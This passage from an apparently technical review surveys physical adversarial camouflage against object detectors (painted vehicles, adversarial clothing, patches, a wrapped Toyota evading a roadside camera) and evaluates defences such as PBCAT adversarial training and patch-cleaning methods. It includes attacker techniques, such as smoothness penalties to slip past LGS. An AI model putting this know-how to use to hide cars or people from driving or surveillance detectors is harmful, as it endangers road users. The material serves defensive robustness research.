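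where $o_b$ is the objectness of box $b$, $p_b$ its score for "car" and $\mathrm{IoU}_b$ its overlap with the true box. Each step therefore works on the box that currently gives the car away most clearly.

Training in many kinds of weather helped the attack only when the renderer lit the car realistically. With the new renderer, which did so, YOLOv3's AP50 fell from 42 to 30. With the old one, the attack became slightly weaker, and AP50 rose from 60 to 64. Without realistic lighting, a foggy or dark background only made the pasted car look more out of place.

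An extended version, *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), fixed a flaw in the renderer that had kept gradients from reaching many points of the texture, leaving them as random noise. Adding light and shadow to the old renderer lowered AP50, averaged over six detectors, from 20.1 to 9.1, and the fix then lowered it only slightly, to 8.2.

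This extended study has the broadest comparison of vehicle camouflages and includes both simulated and physical tests. The simulated test used about 7,700 CARLA images for each camouflage, in the same 16 kinds of weather as the training images but at different locations. For the physical test, the team printed the camouflages and stuck them on 1:12 models of an Audi e-tron. They used a phone to take 4,032 photographs of seven model cars in sunlight, shadow and darkness.

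The table gives AP50 averaged over six detectors. RAUCA targets YOLOv3 and has to transfer to the other five: YOLOX, Deformable DETR, Dynamic R-CNN, Sparse R-CNN and Faster R-CNN. DAS, a 2021 attack, covers only parts of the vehicle's body, such as the roof, bonnet and doors.

| Camouflage | Simulated car | 1:12 model car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1 | 92.4 |
| DAS | 68.3 | 90.5 |
| FCA | 45.2 | 74.4 |
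| DTA | 31.0 | 66.7 |
| ACTIVE | 22.0 | 49.7 |
| RAUCA, extended version | 8.2 | 44.8 |

The camouflages rank in the same order in both columns, which suggests that simulation can reasonably show which of two camouflages is stronger. However, it poorly predicts how well either one works on a scale model. RAUCA left the detectors with 11% of their normal score in simulation and 48% on the scale models. Its lead over ACTIVE shrank from about 14 points to 5, and with Faster R-CNN the two were level.

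The physical test did not include a model car with a random pattern for comparison, and neither did the FCA team's toy-car test or the scale-model test of ACTIVE. In the extended study's simulation of weather absent from the training images, a random pattern lowered the average from 72.9 to 59.1. Some of the drop on the model cars would probably also have occurred with a random pattern, but nobody can tell how much without that comparison.

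The camera positions also differ from those of a driving camera. The photographs show the models from 0, 30, 45 and 60 degrees above the horizontal, and the simulated views range up to 90 degrees, directly overhead. A windscreen camera sees the car ahead almost level, so three quarters of the photographs show a view closer to a drone's. This could matter a lot, because Suryanto and colleagues found that the camera's vertical angle affected attacks more than distance or direction did. An average over all vertical angles may overstate or understate how well a detector would perform on the road.

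It is also unclear what following distance Zhou and colleagues' photographs represent. They give their camera distances as 5 and 10 centimetres, which would correspond to 0.6 and 1.2 metres from a full-size car. These figures may be a mistake, because a phone could hardly fit a model about 40 centimetres long into the picture from 5 centimetres away.

### How much the results vary between tests

Several of these studies tested a camouflage from ACTIVE against YOLOv3, the detector it was designed to fool. Their scores varied considerably, even though the attack and the detector were nearly the same.

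| Test | AP50, ordinary car | AP50, ACTIVE camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| Suryanto and colleagues, simulation | 90.7 | 19.5 |
| Suryanto and colleagues, 1:10 model | 90.8 | 8.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues, first study, simulation | 70.0 | 43.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues, first study, 1:12 model | 77.0 | 23.1 |
| Zhou and colleagues, extended study, simulation in new weather | 59.1 | 17.6 |
| Zhou and colleagues, extended study, 1:12 model | 86.3 | 42.7 |

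In the 1:10 scale test, Suryanto and colleagues photographed two 3D-printed Tesla Model 3s, one plain and one camouflaged, 240 times each at five locations. Newer detectors were more robust than YOLOv3 in this test. YOLOv7, for example, still scored 48.8 on the camouflaged car.

The camouflage worked better on the physical model than in simulation in the first two pairs of tests, but much worse in the last pair. A single correction factor can't convert simulated results into physical ones, because even the direction of the difference changed between two studies from the same laboratory.

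Some of the reasons are fairly clear. In Zhou's first study, the cars in the training images had a finish close to car paint, while in the extended study every simulated car had the finish of a matt sticker, which probably made the simulated camouflages easier to see and so more effective. For the physical tests, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the viewpoints in their first study happened to suit the attacks.

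The first study also photographed the vehicles in artificial fog from a smoke machine. In these photographs YOLOv3 scored 20.0 on RAUCA's camouflage, 16.3 on ACTIVE's and 15.8 on DTA's, so RAUCA's training in fog gave it no visible advantage. Zhou and colleagues report that they could not keep the density of the smoke constant. RAUCA did have an advantage at night, when YOLOv3 scored 13.7 on its camouflage and 24.2 on ACTIVE's.

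This spread matters more when judging a defence than which attack is strongest. If a defended detector scores 45 on a scale model and an undefended one scored 23 in another study, differences between the photographs could account for the whole gain. Only a comparison of both detectors on the same images can show whether the defence helped. These tests also score still images one at a time, so they can't show whether a tracker would have continued to follow the car between missed detections.

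### A full-size car in front of a surveillance camera

In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen, whose noRecognition project had until then made adversarial patterns for clothing, tested one on a real car. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*, he ran about 31 million tests to develop the pattern, wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in it and drove past a roadside Flock Safety camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The camera reads number plates and identifies passing vehicles. Swearingen reported that in this single road test, the camera recorded the Yaris but did not classify it as a car.

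A more detailed account followed in September, when the video channel Donut Media showed its own tests with Swearingen. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen said that the camera saves a photograph only when its confidence reaches 75%. The camera still detected the car when its body was wrapped, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only when the team also covered the windows.

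The attacks in CARLA generally left the windows clear and still hid the car much of the time, but on the Yaris, a wrap over the body alone was not enough. Carscoops attributes this to the camera's use of other evidence, including the wheels and the car's heat, which paint does little to change. That would fit the idea that a detector can use whatever a texture leaves uncovered. However, the test involved one car and a commercial system whose workings are secret, so other explanations are possible, such as the pattern having transferred badly.

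The result is also weak evidence about driving, because the task and the detection thresholds differ. A fixed roadside camera has to determine whether to save a photograph of a passing car, while a camera in a moving vehicle has to keep detecting the car ahead, usually from behind, so that the software can brake in time. A wrap that lowered the confidence from 90% to 70% would defeat a roadside camera that triggers at 75%, but a driving detector with a threshold of 30% would still report the car in every frame. Covering the side windows to achieve that reduction would also obstruct the driver's view.

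## White-box benchmark tests of adversarial training

Adversarial training changes only a detector's weights and doesn't block an attacker's gradients, so a white-box test is fairly simple. Researchers compute a new pattern against the defended detector and measure how many objects the detector still finds. They nearly always use stored or rendered images, because printing a new pattern for every detector would be slow and expensive.

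### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the average loss low. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it low even after an attacker has changed each image:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big].$$

Here $x$ is a training image, $y$ its correct labels, $f_\theta$ the network and $L$ the loss. The inner maximisation finds the most harmful change $\delta$ within the limit $\epsilon$, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image. Each adjustment can make the previous attack ineffective and create a new weakness, so the attacks must be recomputed throughout training.

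The standard way to approximate the inner step is projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L)\big).$$

These are the same kind of gradient steps that attackers use to compute a patch, except that clipping limits each change to at most $\epsilon$. With ten such steps, each weight update needs about ten extra passes through the network.

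A detector's loss has one part for wrong classes and another for badly placed boxes. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, found that the gradients of these two parts often point in different directions. Their method, MTD, makes two attacked copies of each image, one aimed at the class and one at the box position, and trains on whichever raises the total loss more. They tested it on SSD, an older one-stage detector, with 20 everyday classes and changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. MTD raised mean average precision from 1.5 to 29.1 under an attack on the class scores, but lowered it from 72.1 to 48.0 on clean images.

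*On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) retested MTD and two later methods with smaller, more careful attack steps. AARD, one of the later methods, scored 0.7 under attack, down from the 41.5 originally reported. MTD still scored 19.6, but training on the plain combined loss did just as well (20.7), so making two separate attacks seems to have added little.

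Their own recipe, which later papers call AdvOD, starts from a backbone that has already had adversarial training. The backbone is the part of a detector that turns the image into features, which smaller modules then turn into boxes. Engineers usually train the backbone first on a large collection of labelled photographs and then train the whole detector on a smaller set with boxes. Earlier methods used attacked images only in the second stage. AdvOD's backbone has been trained on them in the first stage too, and the second stage updates it at a tenth of the usual learning rate. For Faster R-CNN, this raised AP50 under the class attack from 19.0 to 32.2 and clean AP50 from 58.5 to 69.7.

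The clean score was still well below that of a normally trained detector. On COCO, a standard benchmark with 80 classes, Faster R-CNN's clean AP50 was 62.2 after ordinary training and 49.3 with AdvOD. The drop was proportionally largest for small objects, whose score on the stricter average over several overlap thresholds fell by 38%, from 24.3 to 15.0, compared with 23% for large objects. COCO counts an object as small if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels, which is about the size of a stop sign at 25 metres in the earlier example. A car with this detector might therefore detect unattacked signs later than a car with a normally trained one.

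### Why faint noise helps against printed patterns

A change of four brightness steps looks nothing like a sticker, and it isn't obvious that training on one should help with the other. A simplified calculation suggests why it might. Suppose the detector's score for an object responds to pixel $i$ at a constant rate $w_i$. An attacker who changes every pixel by up to $\epsilon$ can lower the score by at most

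$$\epsilon \sum_{i} |w_i| ,$$

and one who changes only the pixels in a region $M$, but by a larger amount $\beta$, can lower it by at most

$$\beta \sum_{i \in M} |w_i| .$$

Training against the faint attack reduces the sum over the whole image, which includes the pixels in $M$. If all pixels mattered equally, changing every pixel by 4 steps would do as much damage as changing a sixteenth of them by 64. Real detectors are far from linear, especially for large changes, so this calculation gives only the direction of the effect. It also suggests that the protection should disappear as a pattern grows larger and stronger.

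Evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training with faint noise protects against physical attacks. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) found that PGD training gave classifiers only limited protection against three well-known physical attacks, while training on small adversarial rectangles worked much better. Training on faint noise helped a detector more in the PBCAT study, the comparison of patches and clothing textures described earlier. Li and colleagues found that AdvOD raised Faster R-CNN's AP50 against two textures from nearly zero to 30.5 and 39.6, though its designers did not intend it for such attacks. MTD, which lacks AdvOD's adversarially trained backbone, reached 34.5 against one texture and only 1.4 against the other.

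### How PBCAT makes its training images

PBCAT stands for patch-based composite adversarial training. It keeps the min-max objective but adds a mask $M$, which limits a strong change $\delta_p$ to part of each object's box:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta_p \odot M\|_\infty \le \beta} L_d\big(f_\theta(x + \delta_p \odot M),\, y\big) \Big].$$

$L_d$ is the detector's combined loss, and $\beta$ is much larger than $\epsilon$. The training images come about as follows:

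1. PBCAT picks about half of the boxes in an image and places a square patch at random in each, usually near the centre. The side of the square is 28% of the box's diagonal. If the patch always sat in the same place, the detector could learn to find the patch and work out the box from it.
2. It divides each square into 8 by 8 sub-patches, 64 in all.
3. It averages the size of the loss gradient over each sub-patch and keeps the 32 with the largest averages, where a change does most harm.
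4. It shifts the pixels in those 32 sub-patches by up to 64 brightness steps in the harmful direction.
5. It adds a faint change of up to 4 steps to every pixel in the image.

For a car whose bounding box measures 200 by 150 pixels, the diagonal is 250 pixels, the patch is about 71 pixels wide, and the 32 sub-patches cover roughly 8% of the box. In PBCAT's training, a pixel of brightness 100 can change to between 32 and 168 inside the sub-patches, but only to between 96 and 104 elsewhere. A real sticker could make the same pixel black or white, so even the larger changes used in training are milder than what an attacker can print.

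PBCAT reuses gradients to save time. One backward pass gives both the pixel gradient, which improves the attack, and the weight gradient, which improves the detector. PBCAT applies both, repeats this eight times on the same batch of images, and makes correspondingly fewer passes through the dataset. Earlier patch training for classifiers searched for the best position of each patch by trial and error, and in a detector that search would grow with the number of objects in the image. With gradient reuse and AdvOD's adversarially trained backbone, training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for AdvOD.

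### Results on people

Li and colleagues tested the detectors on three attacks that hide people. AdvPatch puts a square patch on each person in a set of photographs. AdvTexture covers a shirt and trousers with a repeated tile, optimised so that any visible piece of the cloth has an effect. AdvCaT also covers the clothes, but computes the pattern on a 3D model of a person and makes it resemble ordinary camouflage. For the two textures, the team rendered a clothed figure into photographs of different scenes, using 376 to compute the pattern and 130 to test it. They recomputed the attacks for each defence. The table gives AP50 for Faster R-CNN.

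| Defence | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | Clean renderings | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ten patch defences (range) | 69.1–96.8 | 19.3–64.4 | 79.4–90.2 | 0.0–6.0 | 0.2–5.8 |
| MTD | 92.3 | 54.6 | 89.4 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| AdvOD | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT roughly doubled AdvOD's score against AdvTexture without training on any clothing textures. The paper reports PBCAT's score as 60.2 in the main comparison but 63.3 in two tables of design variants, for what appears to be the same detector, with identical scores on the other two attacks. Either figure puts PBCAT about 30 points ahead of AdvOD.

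Accuracy on clean images of people barely fell, but the people in these images are mostly easy to find. Li and colleagues acknowledge a slight loss of clean accuracy and give no clean scores for other classes. AdvOD, which scored almost the same as PBCAT on clean images of people, lost 13 points of AP50 on COCO as a whole.

One test did include cars and stop signs. The team put small digital patches, covering 1% to 5% of the bounding box, on objects of all 80 COCO classes. Average AP50 was 18.4 without a defence, 30.7 with AdvOD and 37.8 with PBCAT. PBCAT's gain over AdvOD was much smaller than it was against the textures. The paper reports a separate score only for people, not for cars or stop signs.

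Transfer attacks were much weaker than white-box ones. Patches computed on an undefended Faster R-CNN with two published methods reduced its scores to 31.7 and 54.4, while the PBCAT-trained version scored 90.9 and 86.3 against the same patches. An attacker who guesses that the target had PBCAT training could do better by developing the attack on another detector trained the same way, which reduced AP50 to between 59.9 and 83.1, depending on the pair of detectors.

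The results also depend heavily on the type of detector. FCOS is a one-stage detector, and DN-DETR uses a transformer.

| Detector | Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | AdvOD | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | AdvOD | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

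An attacker would choose whichever texture works best. Against the most damaging texture for each detector, PBCAT left Faster R-CNN with 56.4, FCOS with 26.0 and DN-DETR with 16.8. AdvOD gave DN-DETR no protection against either texture, and it made FCOS more vulnerable to the patch than ordinary training did. The choice of detector therefore seems to matter against textures, although Li, Chen and Hu concluded that it matters little once the backbone is robust. They based that conclusion on faint whole-image changes, which all three detectors resisted about equally, with AP50 between 25 and 28.

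### Which parts of the method matter

Training on square patches alone gave scores of 35.4 against AdvPatch, 1.6 against AdvTexture and 0.8 against AdvCaT. The undefended detector scored 37.3 against AdvPatch, so this training did not protect even against patches. Adding the faint whole-image change raised the three scores to 72.8, 24.9 and 19.5. Also selecting sub-patches by gradient raised them to 77.6, 63.3 and 56.4.

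The middle result is surprising, because AdvOD did better against both textures with no patches. Solid squares may therefore have reduced protection against textures somewhat, a loss that the gradient selection more than made up for. Breaking up the squares was not enough by itself, because the score against AdvTexture was only 14.2 when the team kept a random half of the sub-patches.

Training with bigger patches made the detector worse, even though they more closely resemble a texture that covers most of an object. In a version with 16 sub-patches, doubling the side of the square cut the AdvTexture score from 50.8 to 24.6 and the AdvPatch score from 78.3 to 63.4. Li and colleagues suggest that a large, strong patch destroys so much of the object's appearance that the detector has too little left to learn from. If they are right, training on completely covered cars, the most direct preparation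 for vehicle camouflage, could have the same problem.

PBCAT is also sensitive to seemingly minor settings. Keeping 30%, 50% or 70% of the sub-patches gave AdvTexture scores of 43.7, 60.2 and 19.0. Selecting single pixels instead of sub-patches gave an AdvTexture score of 20.4 but slightly improved the AdvCaT score, to 59.4. The team compared these settings on the same attacks used for the headline results and reported one score per setting, with no measure of variation between training runs. Some of PBCAT's lead may therefore come from picking settings that happened to suit these attacks.

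### Stronger textures

Even a white-box test measures robustness only to the patterns its attack can find. AdvCaT patterns have to look like camouflage and AdvTexture patterns have to repeat, and both restrictions weaken the attack. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removed these restrictions by using AdvCaT's 3D method but letting every point of the clothing take any colour. AdvOD's Faster R-CNN scored 93.7 on people in random textures and 6.0 on people in textures computed against it. The same defence had scored 39.6 against AdvCaT in the PBCAT study. The image sizes and other settings may differ between the two studies, but a large part of AdvOD's apparent robustness probably came from the limits on the attack.

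The team then designed a single outfit to fool several defended detectors at once, had it printed and tailored, and filmed two people turning around in it. They counted a frame as a success if the detector did not report a person in roughly the right place with at least 50% confidence. The outfit succeeded in 96% of frames against the undefended Faster R-CNN and in more than 64% against each of nine defended versions, including AdvOD. PBCAT was not among the nine, so its score of 56.4 against AdvCaT may be equally fragile.

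Attacks have also improved since. *VFACamou* (2026) presents a clothing texture that scored 93.0 against Faster R-CNN, compared with 12.1 for AdvTexture (higher means a stronger attack). *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter to blur suspicious regions of an image before passing it to an adversarially trained detector. It reports a gain of about 22 AP50 points over earlier defences under adaptive attack.

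### Whether digital tests are enough

Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough to judge a defence. Printing errors and changes in lighting weaken an adversarial pattern, so a detector that withstands the digital version should do even better against the printed one.

This is often true of a given pattern, but the ACTIVE camouflage worked better on scale models than in simulation in two of the three comparisons described earlier. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, found that the direction of the difference can depend on the detector. They computed a camouflage called PAV-Camou on a simulated Chevrolet Impala, then printed it and filmed it on a 1:20 scale model. YOLOv3 had a precision of 28.0% on the simulated car and found the scale model in 1.1% of video frames. SSD had a precision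 of 27.6% on the simulated car and found the scale model in 70.5% of frames. Precision and the share of frames are different measures, and YOLOv3 also missed the plain scale model in more than a third of frames, but the change of measure can hardly explain why the camouflage looked far stronger in print against YOLOv3 and far weaker against SSD.

The argument also assumes that conditions on the road match those in the benchmark. Distance, darkness and rain remove visual information that the detector needs, and adversarial training has already made detectors worse at finding small objects. A detector trained this way could miss a distant camouflaged car that it would have found at close range in a benchmark image.

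PBCAT's own physical evidence is four videos, indoors and outdoors, supplied by the AdvTexture and AdvCaT researchers. The ordinary Faster R-CNN often missed the people in adversarial clothing, while the PBCAT version found them "in most frames". The paper gives no rates, so "most" could mean 60% or 99%, and a tracker would behave very differently in the two cases. The clothing almost certainly predates PBCAT, so its patterns would not have been computed against the defended detector. The videos are therefore closer to a transfer test than to the white-box tests in the tables.

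### From clothing to cars and signs

PBCAT's texture tests all used people, so applying the results to painted cars is an inference. There is some reason to expect a benefit, because PBCAT trained on attacked objects of every COCO class, including cars and stop signs. By contrast, training a detector only on attacked stop signs did not protect other classes in later outdoor tests. Painted cars also keep their unpainted parts, which could help a detector recognize them. However, a car body holds a pattern in exactly the shape the attacker modelled, whereas cloth disturbs it by folding and stretching.

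The most direct test on a camouflaged car is less encouraging. Liu and colleagues tried five defences on Faster R-CNN against PAV-Camou in simulation. Adversarial training did best, but it lowered the attack success rate only from 89.8% to 75.6%. A random pattern succeeded against the undefended detector 28.0% of the time. The paper does not describe the type of adversarial training, and the team seem to have used the same camouflage throughout instead of recomputing it for each defence. An adaptive attack would probably have succeeded more often. The result is little evidence about how well PBCAT works, but it suggests that off-the-shelf adversarial training is not enough.

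Results for traffic signs are even harder to interpret. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) describes an attack that uses fluorescent ink on signs, and reports that adversarial training did not notably reduce the attack's success against sign-recognition networks. However, the training also lowered the accuracy of all but one network to below 40%, which is too low for use in a car. Such low accuracy may reflect poor training more than a limit of adversarial training itself.

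*Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021) reports the best result on a driving task. Its YOLOv3 traffic-light detector was trained against patches that have to work on any image. Computing such a patch from scratch for every weight update would take far too long, so the researchers kept ten patches and improved the one in use by a few gradient steps each time. Mean average precision under attack rose from 0.09 to 0.38, and on clean images it stayed at 0.41. With one patch and one gradient step, it reached only 0.17 under attack, because a detector easily adapts to a single pattern without becoming robust to others.

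The patches were digital squares covering less than 0.5% of the image, placed in the scene but not on the lights. They did most of their damage by making the detector report lights that weren't there, so the test is mainly evidence about appearing attacks. The share of real lights that the undefended detector found fell only from 47% to 37%.

In *Adv3D*, Li, Lian and Chen (2023) trained a detector directly on adversarial vehicle textures. They rendered a car with a computed texture and inserted it into images from nuScenes, a dataset recorded by six cameras on a moving car. The texture lowers the detector's confidence in the rendered car and in all the vehicles and people around it. They then pasted stored renderings of that car into 30% of the training images. Mean average precision rose from 0.132 to 0.181 under attack and from 0.248 to 0.255 on clean images. Against a new texture made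 in the same way, the adversarially trained detector scored 0.130, no better than the original detector had scored against the first texture.

The detector had adapted to one car texture because, according to Li, Lian and Chen, the texture stayed fixed during training. They kept it fixed because recomputing it for every update would have required too much computation. PBCAT avoids that extra computation by reusing gradients on flat patches that it adds directly to the image. A version for painted cars would also need a renderer that passes gradients back to the texture at every training step, and it would have to avoid the loss of robustness that larger patches caused in PBCAT.

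## Adaptive attacks and proofs for defences that mask or clean the image

Unlike adversarial training, some defences leave the detector unchanged and alter the image before the detector runs, by smoothing, blanking out or repainting any region that looks like part of an attack. A carmaker could add such a step to an existing detector without retraining it. These defences are harder to test properly, though, because the attacker can target the cleaning step as well as the detector. Most are supported only by experiments, but a few come with a mathematical proof.

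### Cues that give a patch away

JPEG compression is the simplest cleaner. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, which removes much of the finest detail. Faint pixel noise consists largely of such detail. A sticker can instead use broad areas of strong colour, which survive compression almost unchanged. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) say in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* that denoising and rescaling also work less well against patches, because a patch can take any colour. The rounding in JPEG also blocks gradients, but an adaptive attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation.

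Computed stickers tend to pack sharp changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels into a small area. Local gradients smoothing (LGS) finds the blocks of the image where these changes are most concentrated and flattens them there. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) tested LGS on classifiers. When the attacker used a smooth approximation of the cleaning step, LGS was by far the most resistant of the defences compared.

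An attacker can also remove the cue by adding a smoothness term to the loss:

$$L = L_{hide} + \mu \sum_{i,j} \big( |P_{i+1,j} - P_{i,j}| + |P_{i,j+1} - P_{i,j}| \big).$$

The sum grows with the difference between neighbouring pixels of the pattern $P$, so a larger $\mu$ gives a smoother pattern. Zheng and colleagues found that smoother patterns bypass LGS fairly easily, and Wu and colleagues also got smooth textures past it. A roadside attacker loses little by adding this penalty, because the RP2 team's stop-sign stickers already needed one like it to work at a distance.

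Segment and Complete (SAC) trains a segmentation network to mark the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, extends the marked area to a complete patch shape, and removes it. *Segment and Complete* (2021) reports better robustness than earlier defences, even under strong adaptive attacks, with no loss on clean images. It also guarantees that SAC removes the whole patch if the network's mask differs from the true one by no more than a set number of pixels. But an attacker can try to fool the segmentation network too, and Zheng and colleagues found SAC easy to bypass with an adaptive attack. According to Wu and colleagues, realistic patches with irregular outlines also defeat SAC, because it was designed mainly for square, finely textured patches.

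Jedi relies on entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels in a small window are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the window's pixels with brightness $i$. A window of plain red has an entropy of 0 bits, and one with 16 equally common brightness levels has 4. Jedi marks windows whose entropy is high compared with clean images. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, joins the marked fragments into a full patch region, and Jedi fills that region from its surroundings. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) gives Jedi's main result: it found 90% of patches on average and reversed up to 94% of successful attacks. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a version that works as an alarm, running the network on the original and the repaired image and reporting an attack if the outputs differ.

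Low-entropy patterns should get past Jedi, but Zheng and colleagues argue that lowering a patch's entropy also weakens its effect on the detector, so an adaptive attacker gains little. The PBCAT study partly supports this argument, because Jedi kept the highest score when Li and colleagues computed a new patch for each of ten patch defences. But the argument may not hold for every target. The black and white stickers that fooled the RP2 classifiers use only two brightness levels, so their entropy is at most 1 bit before shading and camera blur add more.

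*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses a trained network to mark patch pixels and paint over them with the average colour. It exploits the fact that patches tend to be highly textured and unlike natural images, so a natural-looking pattern is the obvious way to evade it. The second of its two training stages prepares the network for adaptive attacks. Xu and colleagues report the best results at the time on image classification, object detection and video classification. Zheng's team did not include PatchZero in their comparison.

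DIFFender, a more recent cleaner, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into natural-looking pictures. It adds noise to the camera image and uses the model to remove it, producing several reconstructions. These tend to differ from one another where there is a patch, because the patch resembles nothing in the model's training images. DIFFender then repaints that area.

### How the cleaners compare

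Zheng and colleagues tested nine cleaning defences on the same images of people, using 94 patches from 13 attack methods against 11 detectors. The table gives AP50 for people, averaged over the detectors, and the worst result for any patch and detector.

| Defence | What it looks for | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | Regions that a generative model finds unusual | 76.5 | 55.8 |
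| PAD | Regions that differ in meaning from their surroundings | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| LGS | Sharp brightness changes | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| SAC | Resemblance to known patches | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | High entropy | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| DIFFender | Disagreement between reconstructions | 56.2 | 12.0 |

LGS, the oldest of these methods, did better on average than the diffusion model. Cleaning can also make detection worse. YOLOv7, which the patches affected relatively little, scored 65.1 without a defence, 63.7 with NutNet and 56.5 with DIFFender, presumably because the defences removed detail that the detector needed.

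Natural-looking patches, such as pictures of animals, were much harder to detect. Against one set of them, SAC marked almost none of the patch area and left the score unchanged at 73.5. The score was that high because these patches were weak attacks to begin with, whereas the noisier patches lowered it to between 34 and 44. An attacker who uses a patch that a cleaner will miss therefore loses much of the attack's effect.

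SAC's results also depend heavily on its training examples. It scored 4.2 against AdvCloak, a patch unlike those it had trained on, and 71.3 after Zheng's team retrained it on their more varied collection, which still did not include AdvCloak. The same retraining improved Adversarial YOLO, another learned defence, only from 18.3 to 22.4, so more varied examples don't always help much.

In a physical test, the team printed 30 patches and took 540 pictures with a phone at distances of 3 to 9 metres. Defences that had worked well on digital images generally worked well on these photos too. PAD was the exception. It often misidentified people as patches and erased them, so several defences that had been weaker on digital images outperformed it. An image-cleaning defence in a car might similarly erase a van covered in advertising, though the study did not test vehicles.

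These scores are weak evidence of how well each defence would work against an attacker who knows about it, because the team computed the patches on the undefended detectors. When the team tried adaptive attacks, NutNet, the best defence in the table, was more vulnerable than DIFFender, the worst. PAD was largely unaffected.

Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its large segmentation model, which makes useful gradients hard to compute. They attribute DIFFender's resistance to the randomness of the diffusion process. Both explanations are reasons for caution, because Tramèr and colleagues broke several classifier defences that had seemed robust for the same reasons. An attacker with more computing time might also break PAD and DIFFender.

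### Cleaning an object that is covered all over

Even a cleaner that finds every patch pixel can only restore an object if some of it is still visible. The cleaned image is

$$X_{clean} = (1 - \hat{M}) \odot X_{adv} + \hat{M} \odot F ,$$

where $\hat{M}$ marks the pixels that the cleaner considers part of the attack and $F$ is what it paints there. If a printed poster covers a whole stop sign, a perfect mask removes the whole sign, and on a camouflaged car it removes the bodywork.

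If an adversarial texture covered the whole stop sign, PatchZero would replace the sign with a flat octagon in the average colour. A diffusion model might fill the masked area with plausible trees and sky, which would hide the sign more thoroughly than the attack did. It could instead paint a new stop sign, but a model that readily did so would also paint stop signs on blank boards.

The results fit this argument. Zheng and colleagues found that the defences located large patches more accurately than small ones but protected the detector less well against the large ones. In the PBCAT tests, patch defences scored close to zero on people in adversarial clothing.

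A cleaner that only weakens a pattern has a better chance of working because it leaves the object in place. Blurring a camouflaged car keeps its outline and might remove the details that fool the detector. However, the attacker can include the blur in the optimisation and look for a pattern that still fools the detector after blurring.

### ObjectSeeker and its proof

Masking can also work without finding the patch at all. ObjectSeeker, which Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, built around ordinary detectors, covers up half the image at a time, in many different ways, so that some of the masks are bound to hide the whole patch. It works as follows:

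1. ObjectSeeker draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, evenly spaced.
2. For each line, it blacks out everything on one side and runs the detector on the rest, then does the same for the other side. This gives 120 masked images.
3. It also runs the detector on the original image. If a box from the original covers more than 60% of a box from a masked image, it discards the masked one as a duplicate.
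4. It merges the remaining boxes that overlap heavily and adds them to the boxes from the original image.

The third step could give the attacker an opening. The patch is still visible in the original image, so the attacker can produce a false box there to get a correct masked box discarded. But to do so, the false box must cover more than 60% of the correct one, and it then usually covers part of the object as well. The proof makes this exact. Let $b_{gt}$ be the true box around the object, $b_m$ a box of the right class found after a mask has removed the entire patch, and $\tau$ the 60% limit. If

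$$\frac{\tau \, |b_m| - |b_m \setminus b_{gt}|}{|b_{gt}|} > T ,$$

then the final output always contains a box of the right class that covers more than a share $T$ of the object. Here $|b|$ is the area of a box, and $b_m \setminus b_{gt}$ is the part of $b_m$ that lies outside the object.

To certify an object, Xiang and colleagues must find such a box for every position where the attacker might put the patch. Their standard test allows one square patch of any colours, covering 1% of the image. They set $T$ to zero, so any overlap with the object counts as a detection.

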